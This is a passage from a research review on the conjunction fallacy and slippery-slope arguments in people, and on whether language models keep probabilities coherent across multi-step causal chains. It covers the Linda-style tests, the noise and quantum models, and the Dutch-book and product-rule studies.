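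A third possibility is anchoring, in which people start from some number and adjust it too little. For a cause and its effect, Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the anchor is the probability of the effect given the cause. To check whether people were simply reporting that probability, they asked a new group what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack. The group put it at 59%, while students who had committed the fallacy had said on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. So the students had adjusted, but not nearly enough. If people anchor this way, their estimates should fall as a chain gets longer, but too slowly.

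Costello and Watts reject all of these shortcuts. They assume that people estimate a probability soundly, by recalling cases and counting those that match, but misread each case with some small probability *d*. The average estimate is then:

average estimate = (1 − 2*d*) × true probability + *d*

If *d* is 0.05, an event with a probability of 0.1 gets an average estimate of 0.14. Conjunctions take more checking, so Costello and Watts give them a higher error rate, which was 0.09 in their fit to one set of data. At that rate, the subsidy chain and a chain ten times less likely would both get an estimate of about 0.09, so people with this error rate can't tell very unlikely chains apart.

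The table extends these rules to chains in which every step has a probability of 0.8, although researchers tested the rules on one or two events. The anchoring column assumes an adjustment halfway from 0.8 to the correct answer, which is only an illustration.

| Steps | Correct answer | Averaging | Anchoring | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
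| 10 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

With two steps, the columns are so close that an experimenter could easily confuse them. With 20 steps, averaging gives an answer almost 70 times too high, and noise gives one about 9 times too high. The noise column also depends on the assumption that people misread a 20-step chain no more often than a two-step one. If longer chains are harder to check, people's estimates could stop falling as steps are added, or even rise.

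The noise model fits some data well. In simulations of an experiment with ten scenarios, its fallacy rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the observed rates, although the observed rates ranged from 7% to 84% and the simulated ones never exceeded 69%. The marble experiments are evidence against the model. If random error caused the fallacy, students whose answers varied more should have committed it more often, but Nilsson and colleagues found no such relationship. In the last round of the second experiment, the six students who committed the fallacy more than 90% of the time, despite seeing their own estimates, were also the most consistent. Another eight committed it less than 10% of the time. Perhaps some people average and others multiply, so no single curve describes everyone.

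### Did people misunderstand the question?

Critics have long argued that much of the conjunction fallacy comes from language. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and "and" has several uses. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may also take the shorter option to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. People who read the statements in these ways answered a different question from the one intended, and their answers may have been reasonable.

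Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out. They reworded the shorter option to make clear that it covered feminist and non-feminist bank tellers alike, and 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. They also asked people about the tennis champion Björn Borg, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. When other students marked which match results fitted each statement, nearly all of them read "and" and "but" as a logician would. The forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that nobody in the forecasting study could have read "suspension" as "suspension but no invasion", because each group saw only one statement. Nilsson and colleagues explained to their students what a probability is, with examples, and the students still broke the rule on about half of the pairs.

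So misreading can't explain everything, but wording matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second a higher figure. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, 25% did, and the rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting individual men makes it obvious that one group contains the other. Critics reply that a question about numbers of men is less ambiguous, which would explain the drop equally well.

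Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet on for an imaginary $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, down from 85%. Real money made little difference in another of their experiments, which used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students could bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red, or on the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can't be more likely, but it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce. Of the students playing for a real $25, 65% chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those playing for imaginary money.

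Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found a stronger effect with the Linda problem, where paying for a correct answer cut the fallacy rate from 58% to 33%. The results may differ because money makes people check their answers, which helps only if they can see what is wrong. The repeated words "bank teller" make the mistake easier to see in the Linda problem, whereas few of the dice players whom Tversky and Kahneman interviewed had noticed that one sequence contained the other. A causal chain argument in a debate is arguably more like the dice problem, since the shorter claim it should be compared with may not be stated.

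### Slippery slopes

These puzzles resemble the everyday slippery slope argument, which warns that a harmless-looking first action will lead to something much worse. Textbooks usually call it a fallacy, but Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) argued in *The Slippery Slope Argument* that avoiding even an unlikely outcome can be rational if the outcome is bad enough. They had 60 students rate how convincing such arguments were on topics including identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. Each argument described either a likely or an unlikely mechanism, and either a moderately bad or a very bad outcome.

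The students found an argument more convincing when the outcome was more likely and when it was worse, so they weren't showing the probability neglect that Sunstein described. Expected utility theory also requires that making the outcome worse count for more when it is likely, because probability multiplies harm. That pattern wasn't statistically significant here, though Corner and colleagues suspected that they had too few participants and reported finding it in later work. They varied the probability of the whole slide, not the number of steps, so the experiment can't show whether the students discounted longer chains.

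In a second experiment, Corner and colleagues looked at one way a slippery slope might really work: labelling a borderline case can stretch the category, so that the next case seems to belong too. They asked students whether areas of Finland should be protected for their wildlife. If an area with 194 large animal species had qualified, 11 of 15 students said that one with 179 should too. If the earlier area had 218 species, none of 15 did. Other students found a slippery slope argument about the same areas more convincing with 194 species than with 218 (rated 4.0 against 2.6). *And the next thing you know* (Anderson, Scheepers and Ruisch, 2025) summarises a 2011 article by Corner and the same colleagues as finding that people accept these arguments according to how probable the steps seem and how far the first action and the final outcome belong to one category.

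Haigh, Wood and Stewart found in *Slippery slope arguments imply opposition to change* that people infer a speaker's attitudes from a slippery slope argument. Anderson and colleagues, citing the same research, report that these arguments are more persuasive when the conclusion seems to match the speaker's values.

Anderson and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of chain length. They gave 500 people six short arguments, either with a middle step or without one. In the full version of one argument, Dan spends an extra $5 today, then an extra $20 tomorrow, and before long he is broke. The short version goes straight from the $5 to being broke. People rated the arguments as more logical when they included the middle step.

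That is defensible because the participants were rating logic, and the middle step supplies an explanation that the short version lacks. It would be wrong as a judgment of probability, since Dan can go broke without spending exactly $20 tomorrow. In a separate study, Anderson and colleagues asked how likely the chains of events were, but everyone saw the full arguments, so there was no shorter version for comparison.

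They also found that conservatives rated slippery slopes as more logical than liberals did, in samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile. They attribute this to conservatives' greater reliance on intuition. The difference disappeared when they removed the middle step, which suggests that some readers are persuaded more than others by how easily one event seems to lead to the next.

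## Do language models still commit the conjunction fallacy?

Some language models still commit the conjunction fallacy. Recent general-purpose models mostly avoid it on short questions but do worse when they estimate each probability separately. One 2026 model built for automated decisions failed more than half the time on new problems. Newer models have replaced those tested in 2023 and 2024, but the earlier results still show how a model can pass the test without following the conjunction rule.

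### GPT-3.5 and the woman in the café

For *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) planned to give the Linda problem to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In early trials, ChatGPT consistently chose the feminist bank teller. Suri described this in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT got the problem right. The team suspected that training on human feedback had corrected the error.

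They therefore wrote a new problem about a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who sits reading in the corner of a café. It asked whether she is more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 fresh chats. People chose it 10 times out of 20.

Twenty runs of one prompt are weak evidence about other prompts. The mistake is also small here, because someone reading in a café very probably likes to read, so the two options are almost equally likely.

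### Recognising the puzzle or applying the rule

ChatGPT's overnight improvement illustrates a problem called contamination. Language models learn from internet text, which includes many copies of the Linda problem with the answer explained. A model may repeat that answer when given the Linda problem, then fail on a case with different wording.

*Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (Peruchini and Teixeira, 2024) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini 68 times each on the Linda problem and on a new problem about Mary, a science student who is vegetarian, loves jogging and has three dogs. The models had to choose whether Mary was more likely to be a waitress or a waitress active in the environmental cause. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 98.5% on Linda to 42.6% on Mary, and Gemini's fell from 92.6% to 58.8%. Gemini's drop overstates how often it committed the fallacy, since 32.4%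 of its answers about Mary were inconclusive and only about 9% chose the wrong option.

In one reply about Linda, Gemini called the feminist bank teller more probable, named the conjunction fallacy, linked to the Wikipedia article on it, and then called the same option "statistically less likely". The model had clearly been trained on text about the fallacy, but it didn't apply the rule consistently even within one answer.

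A drop in accuracy from Linda to Mary doesn't prove that a model was relying on memory, because Mary might be a harder problem. *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by testing models on two versions of each problem with the same logic and counting only the pairs where a model got one version right and the other wrong. A model that applies the rule should make mistakes about equally often on either version. If its mistakes fall mostly on the version the researchers predicted, the wording is affecting its answers. The paper calls this token bias, after the small pieces of text that models process.

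Their test for memory of Linda placed one solved example in front of each of 500 new problems. The example was either the Linda problem or a similar one about an environmentalist called Bob. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems with the Linda example that it failed with the Bob example, and only 13 the other way round. The standard test statistic is the difference divided by the square root of the total:

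(13 − 110) / √(13 + 110) ≈ −8.7

Chance would almost never produce a value that far from zero. The counts were even more lopsided for Llama 3 70B (253 against 18). GPT-4o showed no such bias when it answered directly (14 against 18).

Jiang and colleagues blamed the name "Linda", but their Bob example also had a different biography and listed the correct option second instead of first. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the name, though it does show that something irrelevant to the conjunction rule changed most models' answers.

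Another of their comparisons is more relevant to causal chain arguments. In 400 problems, they replaced an added detail that fitted the story with an irrelevant one. One problem describes Michelle, who is extremely hungry and finds her refrigerator empty, and asks whether she is more likely to buy food or to buy food because there was nothing to eat at home. GPT-4o got 360 of the 400 problems wrong with the fitting detail but right with the irrelevant one. The reverse happened on 5 problems.

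Memory of the Linda problem can't easily explain that gap, since both versions were new. The model seems to have been misled by how well the detail fit the story, much as people are. Three-quarters of the problems attached the extra claim with "to", "because" or "so that", so they resemble links in an advocate's chain. But when GPT-4o saw three solved examples first, it got nearly all of the problems right. It could follow the rule once the prompt made clear that the problems were testing it. A model judge reading a debate wouldn't normally get that cue.

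### Incoherence without the fallacy

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, avoided familiar puzzles altogether. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair, the models also judged combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "B and not A". Zhu and Griffiths then put the answers into sums that must equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. Two of them are:

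P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' errors resembled those of people. Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out near zero, while sums with more added terms came out too high. A judge that answered 0.5 to everything would show the same pattern, with a total of 0 for the first kind of sum and 0.5 for each extra added term in the second. Larger models' sums came closer to zero, but none of the models was fully coherent.

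Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave as if they mixed a small sample of *N* remembered cases with a prior guess centred on 0.5. If β is the strength of that guess, the average estimate is:

average estimate = (*N* × true probability + β) / (*N* + 2β)

This has the same form as Costello and Watts's noise rule, so it also pushes very low estimates up. With *N* at 10 and β at 1, the formula gives the subsidy chain about 0.08, which is almost 280 times too high. These values are only illustrative. If the same *N* and β apply to every estimate, the order of the probabilities doesn't change, so "A and B" never comes out above A on average. A judge could therefore pass every Linda-style test and still greatly overrate improbable chains.

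### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison with people. The human data came from an earlier study in which 1,451 Americans each made 78 probability judgments shortly before the 2020 presidential election. They estimated the chance that Biden or Trump would win particular states, alone and in combination. One group of questions covered Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and the other Georgia, Montana and Nevada.

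Imannezhad and colleagues took 553 of these participants and created a matching profile for each, with the same age, gender, education and home state. They might tell GPT-5, for example, that it was a 54-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree living in Ohio. GPT-5 then answered the same 78 questions under the same instructions, which were to give its first impressions and ignore the election result. To imitate human memory, they showed it only its seven most recent questions and answers. This produced 43,134 estimates.

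Imannezhad and colleagues call a conjunction fallacy single if the estimate for "A and B" exceeds the estimate for one part, and double if it exceeds both. A disjunction fallacy occurs when the estimate for "A or B" is lower than the estimate for at least one part. They also checked complements, such as whether the estimated chances of Trump winning a state and Biden winning it added up to 1.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
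|---|---|---|
| "And" judgments with a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those that were double | 37.0% | 0.5% |
| "Or" judgments with a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of those that were double | 39.9% | 0.5% |
| Average error in the sum for one state's two outcomes | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average error in the sum for two states' four joint outcomes | 1.250 | 0.001 |

GPT-5 was far more coherent than people, but it still broke the conjunction rule in almost one judgment in five. Most of these violations were small, and the count included any conjunction rated more likely than one of its parts, even by one percentage point. GPT-5's probabilities for complementary outcomes added up to almost exactly 100%. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because the single-state questions came first and GPT-5 could still see its answer for Trump in Ohio when it later judged Biden in Ohio.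 People also had those questions close together, but they did much worse.

The last row of the table helps rule out averaging as a cause of error on long chains. If a judge estimates the probability of "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B, its estimates for the four joint outcomes in two states will add up to 2, provided each state's probabilities add up to 1. GPT-5's added up to almost exactly 1, so it can't have been averaging in this way. People's sums differed from 1 by 1.25 on average, which is much closer to what averaging would produce.

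Imannezhad and colleagues think that GPT-5's answers best fit an early "quantum" model of judgment that Busemeyer and colleagues published in 2011. The model uses the mathematics of quantum theory without implying anything about physics in the brain or the computer. It represents a state of mind as an arrow and each event as a direction. The probability of an event is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the event's direction. Judging one event turns the arrow to that event's direction, which changes the answer to the next question.

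Suppose the arrow is 30 degrees from A and 75 degrees from B, with A in between. Then A has a probability of 0.75 and B has a probability of 0.07. The model assumes that people consider the likelier event first. The angle from A to B is 45 degrees, which gives a probability of 0.5, so the probability of "A and B" is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. That is well above B's probability, but it can't exceed A's, because it is A's probability multiplied by a number no greater than 1. The model therefore allows single fallacies, rules out double ones and keeps complements exact, as GPT-5 almost did.

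It also predicts that the rates of the two kinds of fallacy are positively correlated. The correlation was 0.97 across GPT-5's profiles and 0.03 across people. Imannezhad and colleagues acknowledge that the high correlation might only reflect how few fallacies GPT-5 committed. A good fit to the pattern also isn't evidence that GPT-5 performs anything like this calculation.

When the researchers asked 100 of the profiles about the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates, the conjunction fallacy rate fell to 12.9%, so knowledge of the real result doesn't explain GPT-5's advantage.

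### Models tested in 2026

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 50 conjunction items to five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3. The models committed the fallacy on 0 to 10% of the items. When three of the models were retested in ten languages, their rates ranged from 0.5% for Sonnet 4.6 to 8.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The better models now almost never commit the fallacy on tests like this.

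Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, did much worse. It makes fast decisions for other software and returns choices and probabilities instead of text. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), Jev answered an original conjunction problem correctly all 500 times but got an edited version wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers.

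The team next wrote 30 new scenarios and ran each 500 times. Jev chose the conjunction in 54% of its answers. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven, and on two others its accuracy ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which option came first. Because the 15,000 answers cover only 30 problems, other scenarios might have given a quite different average. Imperatrice and colleagues also caution that the contrast between the original and edited problems doesn't prove memorisation. But it does mean that a perfect score on a famous problem is poor evidence that a model will get another problem right. This matters for model judges because other researchers have already tried using Jev to detect alignment failures in other models' outputs.

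*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested whether language models wrongly infer that "A and B" is probable because A is probable and B is probable. Two independent events with probabilities of 0.6 are each more likely than not, but the chance of both is only 0.36. A debate judge could easily make this mistake several times over by finding each link of a causal chain likely and concluding that the whole chain is likely.

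The benchmark combines this faulty inference with two others, from "might" to "probably" and from "probably" to "certainly". When the questions were worded affirmatively, Gemma 4 31B rejected the three faulty inferences 98% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 65%. Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance both on questions where "yes" was correct and on those where "no" was. Negative wording lowered average accuracy, to 29% on questions beginning "Does it not follow that", which people might also find confusing. But it doesn't account for the poor results, since only 10 models passed the same test when Hasan and colleagues counted just the affirmatively worded questions.

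Hasan and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability, but they didn't test GPT-5. They also asked for a yes or no instead of a number and turned off reasoning wherever they could, so the conflict is weaker than they say. A model might give coherent numbers and still handle the word "probably" badly. Judges that give verdicts in words could therefore be less reliable than the numerical tests suggest.

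### Does reasoning before answering remove the error?

Reasoning before answering seems to help, but it doesn't reliably remove the error. In the 2024 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 360 problems only when they included the irrelevant detail. An instruction to think step by step cut that number to 281. When the prompt also contained three solved examples, the same instruction raised the number from 1 to 72.

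Companies have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models with explicit reasoning generally did better on counterintuitive probability problems, although misleading suggestions still made even strong models less accurate. GPT-5 committed fallacies in 18.8% of its "and" judgments with reasoning on at its default medium setting. The instruction to give first impressions may have raised that rate.

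Reasoning models can also still fall back on memorised solutions. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. Accuracy fell from 75% to 20% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, from 87% to 60% for the reasoning model o1, and from 88% to 74% for its successor o3. On a subset of 64 puzzles, every model did better when the easy version had a new setting unlike the original, so memory of the famous puzzle had interfered with a problem they could otherwise solve.

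None of these experiments tested the same 2026 model on conjunction problems with reasoning on and off. The low error rates of recent models could therefore come from reasoning, better training or more practice on this kind of question.

### From two statements to a long argument

If a model judge fails a conjunction test because a fitting detail makes a claim seem more probable to it, an advocate can make an argument more convincing by adding steps, even though each step should lower the judge's confidence. Jev's results suggest that some current systems can be misled this way.

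Passing a test for the conjunction fallacy is much weaker evidence, because the conjunction rule only requires that a longer chain be no more probable than a shorter version of itself. It doesn't determine how much less probable the longer chain should be. Suppose a judge follows the subsidy argument and rates the probability of the chain so far at 0.45 after the first step, then 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and finally 0.25. The judge never commits the fallacy, but the correct figures are 0.5, 0.15, 0.03, 0.003 and 0.0003, so its final answer is more than 800 times too high.

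The format also makes Linda-style problems easier than judging a debate, because they usually put the short and long claims side by side, and a debate may not. GPT-5 got its election questions one at a time, which is closer to that kind of debate, and its error rate was higher than those of the models on OptimismBench. But the two studies used different questions and models, so the format may not explain the difference.

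Unlike a two-line puzzle, an advocate's case also includes an argument for each step. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable sentence to a scenario, such as a founder's ten years of industry experience, the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 13 to 15 points. Some increase is reasonable, since experience is evidence of likely success. But if an advocate could raise the estimate for each of five steps from a correct 0.30 to 0.43, the compound probability would be about six times too high, and no conjunction test would detect the error.

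## Do models' probabilities fall as a chain gets longer?

In small open models, stated confidence hardly falls as a chain of reasoning gets longer. Some leading models of late 2026 do much better. When a claim has two to five parts and the prompt supplies all the evidence, their probability for the whole claim is usually within a few percentage points of what their own answers about the parts imply. But nobody seems to have published a test on chains with many unlikely steps and a tiny compound probability, as arguments about nuclear war usually have.

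### Confidence in a step and in the solution so far

The closest thing to a direct test is Theron's experiment, in which four small open models rated their confidence in each step of a mathematical solution and in all the steps so far. The models tried each problem eight times, and Claude Opus 5.5 looked for the first mistake in each solution. Theron checked 30 of these solutions without seeing Claude's verdicts and agreed with them on 28.

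A model that is 95% sure of each of six steps should be about 74% sure of all six. Instead, the four models gave roughly the same probability for the chain so far as for its latest step. The table shows their average answers at the first mistake and how many of the analysed solutions contained no mistake.

| Model | Confidence in the step | Confidence in everything so far | Excess over the product of the step confidences | Solutions with no mistake |
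|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.3% | 95.1% | 9.2 points | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 1.7 points | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.6 points | 36% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.7 points | 57% |

The last column is low because Theron kept only problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. Even so, the models' confidence didn't reflect how hard these problems were for them. Only 36% of Mistral's solutions had no mistakes, yet it was more than 99% confident at the step where it first went wrong.

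Six steps at 99.9% multiply to 99.4%, so a model this confident that just repeats its latest figure for the whole chain is only half a point too high. Qwen was a little less confident, which makes the same habit easier to see. The product of its step confidences averaged about 86%, roughly what three steps at 95% would give. Ten steps at 95% would multiply to 60%, and a model still reporting 95% would be 35 points too high.

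The models' answers were coherent on one reading of the prompt, which asked about each step "taken on its own". If that means the step percentages aren't conditional on the earlier steps, the whole solution can be as probable as its least probable step, provided that a model's mistakes at different steps occur in the same attempts. A misread question might cause mistakes in several steps at once, but arithmetic mistakes are probably more scattered across attempts.

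The models' confidence also rarely fell when a solution went wrong. It dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's mistakes and at fewer than 2% of the other models'. The models seldom gave low confidence figures themselves, but they did respond to the ones Theron inserted into their solutions. After a mistake, Phi-4 reached the right answer 24.5% of the time when the inserted figures were 10%, but only 2% of the time when they were 95%. Low figures inserted after correct steps also made the models abandon some good solutions.

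None of the four models was trained to reason at length, and all of them rated their own work while still writing it. Theron's results therefore show a way judges might go wrong, but not how often current judges do.

### Questions with two steps

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested the product rule on trivia questions that take two steps to answer. A question of this kind might ask in which country the director of a certain film was born. To answer it, the model has to work out who directed the film and then where that person was born. For each question they compared two quantities, which they expected to be equal:

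confidence in the whole answer = confidence in the first answer × confidence in the second answer, given the correct first answer

They tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and measured its confidence in three ways:

- They asked the model for the probability that its answer was correct. The two sides of the equation differed by 0.060 on average.
- They asked whether the answer was true or false, and compared the probabilities that the model assigned to those two words. The average difference was 0.268.
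- They generated 16 answers to the same question and took the share that agreed. The average difference was 0.257.

The 0.060 is misleading because the confidence the model expressed in words was close to 1 for nearly everything, and the product of two values close to 1 is also close to 1. Suppose a model gets 60% of the first steps right, 60% of the second steps and 36% of the whole questions. If its stated confidence is 0.98 for all three, the product for the two steps is 0.96, so the measured difference is only 0.02. But its confidence in the whole question is 0.62 too high. This pattern would be easier to detect on a longer chain, since ten steps at 0.98 multiply to 0.82.

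The stated probabilities were also poor on a separate set of factual questions. Both methods that asked the model about its own answer typically missed its actual accuracy by 0.7 or more, compared with 0.25 for agreement between samples. One of the least accurate methods would have ranked first if the product rule had been the only test.

Matta and colleagues also checked how often the model was more confident in the whole question than in its second step alone. The second step should be easier, because the model was given the correct first answer. The model was more confident in the whole question on 31% of the questions when confidence was measured by agreement between samples, but on only 4.9% when it was measured by stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were again so close to 1 that they had little room to differ.

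The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose the model wrongly identifies the film's director as a famous American. It will answer "the United States" all 16 times. If it is then told that the director was someone obscure, its answers may scatter because it lacks information about where that person was born. Its confidence has fallen because of unexpected new information, which doesn't break any rule of probability. The product rule test has a similar problem, because a model can assign a high probability to the country while splitting its probability between two American directors. Some of the 0.257 may therefore reflect other routes to the same answer. A causal chain argument raises the same issue when its outcome could happen in some other way.

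In smaller tests of other models, the average difference between the two sides of the equation ranged from 0.244 to 0.320, and larger models were not clearly better. The models gave the whole a higher probability than the part on 14% to 40% of questions, but the reported margins of error imply only about 14 to 40 questions per model. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the difference for Llama 3 8B from 0.244 to 0.144. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

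### Betting against a model

Another way to measure incoherence is to treat a model's probabilities as prices for bets. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.2 that a rival will attack, and 0.3 that it will attack and use nuclear weapons. A gambler can buy a bet on the attack from the judge for 20 cents and sell the judge a bet on both events for 30 cents. Each bet pays a dollar if it wins. The gambler starts 10 cents ahead and keeps that 10 cents if neither event occurs. If both occur, the payouts cancel out and the gambler still keeps the 10 cents. If only the attack occurs, the gambler gains another dollar.

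A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) compares models by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In the example, a profit of 10 cents on two one-dollar bets is 0.05 per dollar. This is also the smallest correction that would make the judge coherent, because moving each probability by 0.05 would make both 0.25.

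Andrews and Sarkar applied this measure to forecasts of share prices. They showed each model a company's last 60 daily returns, usually without naming the company, and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. The model then gave the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, which makes 14 events. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers. In one set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two together. Those numbers allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.011.

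Across 100 such forecasting tasks, all 15 models were incoherent to some degree. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with 0.199. Accuracy varied far less between models, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. The 15 included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which newer versions have since replaced.

The events most like a causal chain are joint ones, such as two shares both rising or one share rising several days in a row. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B questions about pairs of shares, and adding the joint events raised the gambler's average profit by 0.0024. Adding questions that linked up to four days in a row also raised it. But adding questions can never lower this profit, because the gambler can ignore them, so part of the rise is not evidence that joint events are harder.

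They dealt with this by comparing two kinds of sets, each with eight questions. In the first kind, the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single probabilities. For example, the chance that share A rises sharply is the sum of the chances that it does so while share B lands in each of its four ranges. In the second kind, the joint probabilities did not have to add up to a single probability. Profits were higher in the first kind, by 0.001 for two shares and 0.002 for two days. This comparison is fairer, though the first kind still contains one more equation that the model's answers can violate.

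### Separate chats and shared ones

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models contradict themselves most when they answer related questions in separate sessions. A model judge may do this when it scores a short argument in one session and a longer version in another. The researchers asked three models about related events, using forecasting questions such as whether an upcoming Spider-Man film will score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. One group of questions tested nested events, where a score of 90% or higher, for example, must be at least as likely as 95% or higher. The other groups tested whether probabilities added up to 1 and whether different descriptions of the same event got the same answer.

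When each question had its own chat, Filbry and colleagues could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to 1 scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Each rule had only ten scenarios, and the rates don't measure how large the contradictions were. Still, the large drop suggests that these models can apply the rules when their earlier answers are in the same chat.

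Evidence from inside the models suggests that their probabilities for separate questions aren't always so inconsistent. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. They used it in 12 open models, on single statements and on statements of the form "Given x, P". The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the median correction needed to make them so was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the topic. Some of this coherence may come from the classifier and not the model. The test covered no more than two statements at a time, so it doesn't show what happens over a long chain.

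Andrews and Sarkar tried several other ways of asking GPT-OSS-120B about the same 14 events:

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count those returns itself, then use judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
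| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Average five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant note from the user | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

Averaging the model's answers did little to reduce its incoherence because it gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases.

The notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70%. In the most harmful ones, the user claimed to feel optimistic or to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A user's optimism might carry a little information about a share, but it should shift all the related probabilities together. The effect was modest in absolute terms, since ten times this model's usual profit is still only about 0.02. Debate speeches are full of headlines,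 emotional language and confident numbers, so a model judge may face more of this interference than a forecaster.

Surprisingly, giving the model a sensible procedure made it less coherent, while giving it the finished counts helped. Perhaps the model counted differently in different sessions, though Andrews and Sarkar didn't establish the cause. Asking about all the related events together worked best, but a judge's prompt would need to list them all, and advocates usually mention only the ones that help their case.

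### Too high, or only inconsistent?

Average deviations and betting profits measure the size of a mismatch but not its direction. Suppose one model rates a whole chain at 0.4 when its own step probabilities multiply to 0.2, and another rates it at 0.2 when they multiply to 0.4. Both deviate by 0.2, but only the first rated the chain too high for its own steps. So the 0.257 from Matta and colleagues and all the profits from Andrews and Sarkar are evidence of inconsistency but not of overestimation.

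Theron's excess over the product shows the direction of a model's inconsistency, as does a count of cases where the model gives a narrow event a higher probability than a broad one that contains it. But these measures only compare the model's answers with each other. If its probability for a whole chain is too high given its probabilities for the steps, the error may be in the probabilities for the steps. A tester needs to know the correct probabilities to tell where the error is.

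Measuring errors in percentage points also makes mistakes about improbable chains look trivial. The correct probability of the subsidy chain is 0.0003. A judge that estimated 0.0023 would be off by only 0.002, the same as GPT-OSS-120B's average profit, but its estimate would be almost eight times the correct probability.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, avoided some of these problems by testing seven recent models on questions with known answers and recording which way they erred. The test uses the law of total probability, which says that a claim's probability is an average over the possible states of something uncertain:

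P(claim) = P(claim given Z) × P(Z) + P(claim given not Z) × P(not Z)

More than half of the test questions concerned claims with several parts, all of which had to be true. In one example, an invented publisher had to be an American company based in a certain building, and it had to publish an invented author's books, which had to cover certain subjects. The prompt listed reports about these parts from sources with different track records. The correct probability that the company published the author was 0.487, and if it did, the whole claim had a probability of 0.939. If it didn't, the claim was false, so the second half of the formula was zero. The probability of the whole claim was therefore 0.487 × 0.939, or about 0.46, which is the product rule for a chain of two steps.

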